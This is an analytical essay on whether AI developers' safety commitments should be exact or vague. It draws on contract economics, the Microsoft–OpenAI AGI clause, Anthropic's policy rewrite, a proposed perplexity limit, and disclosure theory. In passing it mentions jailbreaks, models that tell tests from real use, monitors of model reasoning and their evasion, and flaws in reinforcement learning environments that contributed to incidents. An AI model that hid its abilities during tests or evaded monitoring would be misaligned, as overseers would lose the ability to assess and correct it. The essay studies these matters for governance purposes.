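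But the seller could retaliate. After learning the price, the seller chose between normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller would choose it only out of resentment.

When costs were low, sellers chose low quality in about 6% of trades under rigid contracts and about 25% under flexible ones. Buyers paid more under flexible contracts, about 51 on average compared with about 41 under rigid ones, so low pay doesn't explain the difference. Fehr and colleagues attribute it to what sellers felt entitled to. Sellers who had competed for a fixed price accepted it as fair, while those with flexible contracts could hope for the top of the price range and were disappointed to get something near the bottom. Buyers earned more on average from rigid contracts, even though these sometimes prevented a trade.

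Larkfield's statement that it "may consider" a delay also lets people expect anything from no delay to one lasting months. A safety researcher who hoped for months may resent a three-day delay more than a colleague who had been promised three days would. If readers react like the sellers, some of them will punish Larkfield even when it hurts them too, which would make vague promises riskier than they look.

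The players couldn't build trust because they kept changing partners. Two companies that expect to deal with each other for ten years have a reason to use a flexible contract generously and to forgive small disappointments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against open-ended contracts between long-term partners, and is probably more relevant to the relationship between a developer and the strangers who read its website.

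### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI depended for years on a term that neither side could measure. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in return for access to its technology. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to that technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

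According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, it isn't clear whether anyone could measure if a system met that definition before it was in real-world use, and the economic value of many jobs is hard to determine. Reuters thinks the clause was probably an easy concession at the time, because AGI seemed remote and nobody had much to gain by arguing about it.

OpenAI's temptation to declare AGI grew with its revenue. Microsoft eventually invested about $13 billion, and OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Declaring AGI would essentially end those payments, saving OpenAI about $2 billion a year for every $10 billion of annual revenue. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would do so early (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft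 rift hinges on how smart AI can get* says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed the company could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that it was possible.

Microsoft couldn't easily walk away. Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the investment was a "one-way door" that had created a "massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure as a more conventional company, and it couldn't collect all the money investors had promised without restructuring. Each could hurt the other by refusing to cooperate, so they rewrote the clause instead.

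| Version | How the companies would know it was AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would say so | Its rights to OpenAI's new technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits | The same |
| October 2025 | Independent experts would verify OpenAI's declaration | Its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and access to research methods |
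| April 2026 | They no longer need to know | Nothing |

The 2023 version contained a number, but it referred to the profit OpenAI's systems were capable of earning, so the companies could still have argued about whether they had reached it long before OpenAI made that much. In the next version, OpenAI (2025) gave up the power to decide alone whether AGI had been reached, and Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if they reached AGI. This is close to what Scott and Triantis recommend, since it kept the definition and improved the procedure for settling a dispute. In February, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contract's definition of AGI hadn't changed.

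Two months later, the companies stopped relying on the AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Willison both concluded that the clause was gone.

Other industries have also moved away from vague triggers. Reuters cites catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. After a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, these bonds moved towards triggers anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often agree to pay more if the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

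The relationship did help Microsoft and OpenAI keep working together through nearly a year of difficult negotiations and find terms that both could accept. But it couldn't support the vague clause once billions of dollars depended on that clause. That is a bad sign for other vague promises that are easy to make while a dangerous model seems far away, such as a promise to pause "if necessary".

### Who could enforce a public safety promise?

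Microsoft had to agree to every change in its contract, but Anthropic could withdraw its unilateral pause commitment without anyone else's agreement. Many of the people the commitment was meant to protect may not have heard about the withdrawal.

Even a major donor may have no agreement to enforce. Musk acknowledged in court that he had no contract setting terms for his early donation to OpenAI. He had relied on its founding mission and charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's other founders were less trusting when Musk wanted control of a proposed for-profit company in 2017. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only at the start but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman had a strong incentive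 to make Musk look bad, but if his account is right, his co-founders quickly saw the problem with an open-ended promise when Musk was the one making it.

A public safety promise could still work like a relational contract if somebody who cares about it has something the developer wants.

| Who might enforce the promise | What they can withhold | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their work | They may think a rival would be worse |
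| Customers | Their business | They may prefer the better model |
| Investors | Money | They may profit from the breach |
| Governments | Contracts and political support | They may want faster progress |
| Rivals | Their own restraint | Racing ahead would endanger them too |
| People with no dealings with the company | Very little | They may never learn of the breach |

A further difficulty for customers is that each one matters so little to Larkfield. If one customer is worth 0.1 a year, then with d = 0.9 the threat of losing that customer can deter a temptation of at most 0.9. Deterring a temptation of 90 would take 100 such customers, all prepared to leave over the same breach. The audience costs that political scientists describe similarly depend on many people being prepared to punish the same breach.

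Rival AI developers are few and watch each other closely, so in some ways they are better placed to enforce open-ended promises, but they still need a way to check on each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a plan to probe each other's models after it had reached the contracts stage. If so, they found it hard to agree even on testing, which should be much easier than agreeing to slow down.

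Relational contracts work less well for catastrophic risks than for ordinary business, because the formula includes only Larkfield's own gains and losses. Suppose breaking a promise is worth 95 to Larkfield, its relationships are worth 90, and the breach creates a 1% chance of a disaster in which other people would lose 100,000. The relationships wouldn't stop Larkfield from breaking the promise, because it would come out 5 ahead, even though everyone else would lose 1,000 on average. Its executives might still hold back because they don't want to hurt anyone, or because the disaster could kill them too.

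Losing customers would also punish the company too late if the breach caused an irreversible disaster. If nothing bad happened, most customers would probably stay, and the company might conclude that it was right to take the risk. A supplier that delivers a bad batch of parts can apologise and send a better one, but Larkfield would have no such remedy after an epidemic.

People can sometimes punish a company for a near miss. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which was far short of a catastrophe, and the company paused some of its work. Such punishment gives developers a reason to be careful before anything worse happens, but only if a near miss happens first and outsiders find out about it.

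Open-ended promises are safer when they are tested often and a single breach does limited damage. If Anthropic publishes a poor risk report, METR can criticise it, readers can trust the next one less, and Anthropic has a few months to do better. A promise to stop before a model becomes catastrophic may be tested only once, and nobody will have seen beforehand how the company interprets it.

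## The case that imprecise promises can make AI safer

An AI developer could keep every precise promise it makes and still become less safe. Its safety staff might spend the year on whatever the promise measures and neglect the dangers it leaves out. If admitting a bad test result would stop the company from selling a model, employees will look for reasons not to admit it. A promise written before the company understood the problem could commit it to years of the wrong work. And if critics treat every missed target as a betrayal, companies will promise only what they were going to do anyway.

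Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, has made all of these arguments. When the new policy came out in February 2026, he published a long account of what he thought had gone wrong with the old one. He objects more to rigid promises than to exact ones. A company can publish an exact goal and say openly that the goal may change, so his account supports vague wording less than it first seems to.

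### What a target leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why an employer may do better not to reward a result it can measure well. In one of their examples, teachers paid by test scores teach what the tests cover and neglect things like curiosity and creative thinking. A teacher's time is limited, so a stronger reward for the measured task leaves less time for the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

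Suppose Larkfield's safety team has 100 weeks of staff time a year. It can spend them on getting models under the 10-point limit for helping novices, which an outside laboratory measures, or on looking for unforeseen dangers, which nobody can measure. Let the protection from each task be the square root of the weeks spent on it, so that the first few weeks help the most. A team that just wants the safest result will split its time evenly, but a team that has to be sure of meeting the limit must spend 90 weeks on that task.

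| | Protection without a target | Protection with the exact target |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm, which spends 100 weeks either way | 14.1 (50 weeks on each task) | 12.6 (90 and 10) |
| Careless firm, which spends 10 weeks unless it has to spend more | 4.5 (5 weeks on each task) | 9.5 (90 and 0) |

The target makes the careful firm about a tenth less safe and the careless firm more than twice as safe. An outsider who doesn't know whether Larkfield is careful should want the target unless there is more than a 77% chance that the firm is careful. These numbers are invented, but Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak rewards also depends on people doing some useful work without reward.

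A firm can also meet a measured target while defeating its purpose, which is called Goodharting after the economist Charles Goodhart. If Larkfield trained its model to fail at the laboratory's stand-in task, the gap would fall below 10 points, but someone working on a real pathogen might get just as much help as before. Karnofsky expects more Goodharting when the people who must carry out a safety measure think it is unreasonable.

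There is good evidence from schools that targets have these effects. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob studied what happened when Chicago attached serious consequences to its reading and mathematics tests. Scores on those tests rose sharply, but teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more pupils back a year, and shifted effort away from science and social studies. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI developers' safety teams.

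Larkfield could drop the target and rely on its staff's judgment instead, but pressure affects judgment too. An executive willing to manipulate a test to get under 10 points could more easily decide that a 14-point gap isn't "meaningful uplift". Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, in which people argue for the conclusion that suits them. He replies that a rigid policy can commit a company to the wrong action when circumstances change.

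### When nobody wants to cross the line

As people generally understood Anthropic's old policy, it would have required security against theft by governments once models reached either of two levels of ability, one for weapons and one for AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something about as drastic.

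He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished he weren't in that position.

Such pressure can do the most damage when the evidence is unclear, which Karnofsky expects it to be for a long time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite efforts that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. During those months, anyone who wanted to avoid declaring a threshold crossed could have found respectable reasons.

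Governments also avoid admitting things that would oblige them to act. US law cuts off most aid to a country whose army has overthrown its elected government. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration concluded that the law didn't require it to decide whether this had been a coup, so it didn't. Congress had made the condition for cutting off aid fairly clear, but hadn't required the administration to say by a certain date whether it had been met.

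Larkfield could reduce this problem by making an exact promise about reporting. Within 30 days of each major test, it would publish whether it thinks the model has crossed the line, how confident it is, and whether its outside reviewers agree. The staff would still feel some pressure to give a convenient answer, but less than if an inconvenient one automatically halted sales.

Anthropic has moved in this direction, since it must now publish risk reports but doesn't have to pause if the findings are bad. In September it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. The company published these figures without promising to keep any of them below a limit.

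Karnofsky expected risk reports to become more honest once bad findings no longer carried excessive consequences. Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk in August fits his prediction, but its models had also become more capable, so this one change is weak evidence.

A company that doesn't want to declare a threshold crossed can also change the threshold. There is some sign of this pressure under the old policy, since Anthropic dropped one threshold for AI research soon after it had trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

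But vague wording would relieve this pressure only by making the admission unimportant. If Larkfield had promised merely to "consider" a pause, nobody would need to pressure its testers, because the company could do as it liked whatever they found. The pressure Karnofsky describes is partly a sign that Anthropic's promise had some force.

### Working on the wrong problem

The old policy pushed Anthropic to take security more seriously, and Karnofsky thinks the results were mixed. The company built up its security staff and tools faster than it otherwise would have. It also focused on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a much wider range of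 attacks.

Some of the confusion arose because the policy was too vague. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. If it was, Karnofsky thinks it was unrealistic in the time available; if not, Anthropic could probably have met it without the limits on data. Adding one sentence to the policy could have made clear to the security team which standard it had to meet.

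The next level of safeguards caused a different problem. The goals were so distant that staff could either put a lot of effort into long shots that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a good goal is ambitious but achievable. He says that he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

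His best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that catch requests for help with things like biological weapons, largely because the policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks. Other teams then had to run the filters in Anthropic's products, keep their costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get companies that resell the models to use the filters too. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a shared goal and an officer who tracked it. When somebody proposed loosening the filters, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

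Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like its policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort. But the target was fairly definite. It covered particular uses of the model, applied from a particular level of ability, and came with a written public report on whether Anthropic had met it. The case suggests that a definite goal can influence a large company when the main penalty for missing it is embarrassment, but it doesn't show that a vague promise can. Anthropic's new roadmap is also supposed to work through definite goals and the risk of embarrassment.

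Karnofsky also has a personal stake in the argument. He works for Anthropic, he spent about a year pushing for the change he defends, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Some of what he says does go against his own interests. He helped design the approach he now criticises, and he admits that the new policy requires Anthropic to publish reports and roadmaps but doesn't require them to be good. But outsiders can't check which security work Anthropic neglected, or whether its staff would have done that work under a looser policy.

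### A speed limit for AI

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that AI companies could use to limit their models, and the ensuing argument tested several of Karnofsky's worries. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity on a text of n tokens is

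−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower. Developers also call this pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

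Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed people should loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits.

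Choosing the number would have been hard. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the latest model's log-perplexity at the old pace, but less than four months at the new one. A company that had committed to a figure in 2025 could easily have regretted it.

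Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit, including that it misses whatever a model learns through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability.

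| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The shift Kaplan expects resembles Holmström and Milgrom's problem, except that companies would hold back on pretraining, which others measure, and do more reinforcement learning, which others don't measure.

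His remaining objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens.

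Larkfield could be subtler. Suppose its model gives every correct token a probability of one half. The company then retrains the model to give one punctuation mark, which makes up 1% of the text, a probability of 1 in 20,000. The model's log-perplexity rises from 0.69 to 0.79. At this year's pace, that increase would hide about seven months of progress, though the model would be as good as before at nearly everything.

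Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies keep to it. They argue that perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, an argument that a model is safe enough. This seems right, because Larkfield would have to tamper with its model to get around the limit, and auditors who read its training code might catch it. It could get around the safety case promise by writing any argument and calling it viable.

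Some of the other problems look fixable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text for testing every company's models.

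They are more worried that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it was lifted. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of such discoveries as early as 2027.

Kaplan wants developers to track three more things rather than use vaguer language: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures. Measuring more of what matters is one way to reduce the distortion that Holmström and Milgrom describe, but each new measure has its own difficulties. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that the company redacted had several plausible interpretations,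 and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

Making a rule broad can also make it harder to game. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) aims to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, even if they relabel their work to escape the limit. Counting everything a company does would be the simplest solution, but the company would then gain nothing by moving computers to safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some safety work and count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

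Kaplan's article also suggests that California's SB 53 uses an outdated threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations the same way, those models fall outside its definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because companies are learning to do more with the same amount of computing power.

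The legislators seem to have expected this, since SB 53 requires a state department to review the definition every year. That is a better way to deal with ignorance than writing "highly capable models" and letting each company decide whether its models qualify.

### Do critics who demand precision get smaller promises?

Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy in 2023 if he had known people would treat later changes as dishonourable. He thinks this attitude makes companies afraid to try things and to admit mistakes. If he is right, critics who attack Anthropic for withdrawing its pause commitment are discouraging other companies from making one.

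The evidence for this is indirect. Bozanic and colleagues found that companies publish fewer earnings figures when the future is uncertain, and Anthropic kept its promises about delaying development out of the document that California can enforce. But nobody can observe the promises that companies would have made to more forgiving critics. The recent retreat from pause commitments is also inconclusive, because competition could explain it just as well.

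A smaller promise may also achieve more. Suppose Larkfield normally tests its models for four weeks. It would promise ten weeks if critics forgave shortfalls, and six if they didn't. If strict critics hold it to six weeks, forgiving critics get a better result only if it tests for more than six. A company that means well might get most of the way to ten, while one that only wants the publicity might stay at four.

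Karnofsky wants people to judge each policy change on its merits, so that it is hard to replace a good policy for bad reasons but still possible to make other changes easily. That is reasonable, but it requires wording exact enough to show what has changed. People could argue about whether Anthropic was right to withdraw its pause commitment because they could compare the old text with the new one. If the company had promised in 2023 only to take appropriate care, it could have made the same decision in 2026 without revising its policy.

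## How to tell honest uncertainty from deliberate vagueness

A company that promises only to take appropriate care may be hiding what it intends to do, or it may not yet know what such care will involve. Economists have studied a simpler case, in which a firm stays silent about something it could prove.

Suppose a laboratory grades developers' safeguards from 0 to 5, and every grade is equally common. A developer can publish its grade or keep quiet, but it can't fake the grade, and everyone knows that every developer has one. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they will estimate its grade at 2.5, so developers with a 3, 4 or 5 will do better by publishing. Readers will then work out that the silent developers have a 0, 1 or 2, and lower their estimate to 1. That gives developers with a 2 a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate to 0.5, so those with a 1 publish too.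 In the end only developers with a 0 stay silent, and readers can treat silence as a 0.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument independently in 1981, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. It applies to loose claims too. A developer with a 3 could truthfully claim "at least 3", so a wary reader will assume that one claiming "at least 2" has exactly a 2. Readers can learn something from a loose claim here because the firm could have proved an exact one. In the cheap-talk game, exact claims weren't believable because nobody could check them.

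### When the firm may not know

Managers often keep quiet anyway. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation, which is that investors may not know whether a manager has anything to disclose. In the example, some developers may never have had their safeguards graded and can't prove that they haven't. The table shows what happens if readers draw the right conclusions.

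| Chance that a developer has a grade | Grades that developers keep quiet about | Readers' best guess about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 and 1 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0, 1 and 2 | 2.1 |

At 80%, a developer with a 0 benefits from its silence, because readers think it may have no grade. This hurts the developers that really have no grade, because readers also put their safeguards at 1.4, when they would average 2.5.

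AI developers often don't know what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability even after testing for it. A developer that has found something alarming can therefore plausibly claim to be unsure.

Dye's later paper *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has information. An outside evaluator could therefore help just by confirming that a developer had finished a test, even if it couldn't publish the result.

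### Readers who trust too much

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of silence, and many aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021) found that senders in a simple disclosure game revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studies vague claims as well as silence. Its example is a college ranked tenth, which is likely to call itself a "top 10 college". In the experiment, held in Munich, 158 people played 15 rounds, half as senders and half as receivers. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and earned more if the receiver guessed high, while the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. Senders couldn't lie. In one version they could name any range that contained the number, and in the other they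 had to give the exact number or stay silent.

When senders could use ranges, those with a 3 most often sent "3 to 5". On average, the true number was 13% of the way up from the bottom of the range, but receivers guessed 25%. For a range of 2 to 5, that would mean guessing 2.75 when the truth averaged 2.39. In the other version, senders with a 0 or 1 almost always stayed silent, and receivers also guessed too high when senders were silent.

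About 57% of receivers hardly ever guessed the middle of the range, which is the natural guess for someone who forgets that the sender chose the range. The rest did so more often. Receivers improved with practice. When ranges were allowed, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. But they learned the true number after every round, whereas someone who reads that a model gives no "meaningful uplift" may never find out how much it gave.

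Banning ranges reduced the trusting receivers' errors by about a quarter of a point. Across all receivers, the improvement was much smaller and not statistically significant. It became significant when Deversi and colleagues left out the 30% of rounds in which senders hadn't played as the theory predicts, a choice they made after seeing the data. They argue, plausibly, that companies make fewer such mistakes than students do.

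Putting the number next to the phrase is a less drastic remedy than a ban. Stiftung Warentest, which tests consumer products in Germany, lets companies advertise a verdict such as "very good" only if they also give the exact mark.

However, every sender in the experiment knew the number. Deversi and colleagues accept that an organisation may use vague words because it is uncertain, and that forcing it to be exact would then make readers too confident. Readers who assume the worst case whenever a firm is vague will be unfair to honest firms, but if they assume the average case, firms that are vague on purpose will fool them.

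### What to look for

A firm that doesn't know something can still be exact about what it will do to find out. Larkfield could write:

> We do not yet know how large a gap would be dangerous. By 1 March, our head of safety will publish a limit, or explain what evidence is still missing.

An evasive firm could write this too, but by March it would have to produce either a limit or an explanation. The table gives possible checks for readers and reasons an honest firm might still look bad.

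| What to check | Why a bad answer is suspicious | How an honest firm might still do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Are other developers exact about the same point? | If they are, it is at least possible | The others may be guessing, or may not expect to have to keep the promise |
| Has the firm fixed dates, procedures and who decides? | It can do this without knowing what it will find | It may be reorganising, or may fear that deadlines will lead to rushed work |
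| Is the wording loosest where the duty would cost the most? | Ignorance alone has no reason to follow cost | The most expensive duties often concern future models, which nobody understands yet |
| Does the wording become more exact as the firm learns more? | A firm that has learned more should be able to promise more exactly | It may have learned that its old number was meaningless |
| Does the firm explain its changes? | Good reasons are usually worth giving | The reasons may reveal a security weakness, or its lawyers may object |

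### How much one sign proves

Suppose a reader thinks that Larkfield is equally likely to be honest or evasive. Suppose also that 60% of honest firms set a date for reviewing a vague promise, and 20% of evasive firms do. These figures are invented. If Larkfield sets a date, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is honest as

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If the firm doesn't set a date, the chance falls to 33%. Neither result is close to conclusive, because 40% of honest firms don't set one either.

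The answer also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who gave Larkfield only a 20% chance of being honest would raise that to 43% after seeing the date. So two people could read the same framework, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to trust the company.

Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. If naming a decision-maker were as informative as setting a date, and independent of it, a firm that did both would have a 90% chance of being honest, starting from even odds. But the signs may not be independent. If the same lawyer routinely adds both to every policy, the second provides no further evidence.

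Signs of honesty also become less reliable once firms know that readers look for them. A review date is easy to add. If half of evasive firms started adding one, seeing a date would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a firm is honest from 50% to only 55%. A record of holding the last three reviews on time would be harder to fake.

### What the twelve frameworks show

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

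A low score doesn't prove evasion. Companies lost points for omitting a subject as well as for being vague about it, and they could gain points for a clear promise that required too little. The scoring was also partly subjective, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%, isn't always sharp. They checked one another's scores and published their reasons, so readers can dispute particular judgments. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

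Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, so it doesn't reflect the withdrawal of the pause commitment or any later revision.

Even so, the results help with the comparison between peers. The median score for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%, and a company using every best practice would score 75%. For risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, developers have less excuse for being vague about who decides than about how much risk is acceptable.

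However, some peers may find it easy to be exact. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that led in model capabilities, and such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises. Comparing companies also doesn't help when all of them are vague. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. The companies might not have known what the figure should be, or none might have wanted to be the first to publish one.

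Evasion is easier to spot in procedures, because a company can choose them without solving any scientific problem. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for saying how often they would test their models. The twelve did better on how they decide whether to develop or release a model, where ten scored at least 50%.

The companies were much looser about what would require them to stop. None scored more than 50% for its promise to halt if safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta committed clearly to stopping, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the commitment might not apply if a rival had already released something equally dangerous. The low scores fit the idea that companies are vaguer about more burdensome commitments. They also fit honest uncertainty, since the decision to halt depends on evidence about models that don't exist yet.

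Amazon is only an apparent counterexample, because what matters is how much more a promise would require a firm to do. Security is expensive, and the company devoted nearly three pages to it and named the encryption standards it uses. But Amazon already protects its cloud customers' data, so it could promise much of this at little extra cost.

All twelve companies also scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and uncertainty is a poor explanation for this gap. A company worried that a report would help attackers could have promised not to interfere except to remove that kind of detail. Anthropic has since accepted roughly these terms for the METR staff working in its offices, so a narrower promise was evidently possible.

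### When a company becomes less exact

Stelling and colleagues could compare successive versions of the frameworks of two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI. Both had weakened some of their commitments without a clear justification. Two companies are too few to show a trend, but the changes are specific enough to examine.

In one version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research. In the next version, it compared the pace only with "historical rates". The company may have found, as Anthropic did, that such a threshold is hard to measure. But it also stopped naming the three councils that oversaw the framework and referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Uncertainty is unlikely to explain that change, because the company would have known which councils it had. It may just have wanted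 to avoid revising the document whenever a committee changed, although it could have listed the names on a separate page.

The xAI case looks worse. In a February 2025 draft, the company set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities and committed to having outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately. In July, it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In the final version in August, xAI removed the thresholds and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement immediately and "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications.

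xAI presumably knew more about its models in August than in February, yet it promised less, and the missing promises were ones that could have become expensive. A reader shouldn't count these as several independent signs, because a single decision to loosen the document would explain them all. There is also an innocent explanation. Companies publish drafts in order to improve them, and xAI may have decided that its thresholds were too low to indicate real danger. If so, it could have published that reasoning.

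Anthropic explained at length why it withdrew its pause commitment, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. An explanation gives critics something to dispute, but a company can also write a persuasive one for a change that merely suits it. California now requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change, so both honest and evasive firms will have to give some. Readers will then learn more from what the reasons are, and especially from whether the company had mentioned the problem before the old wording became inconvenient.
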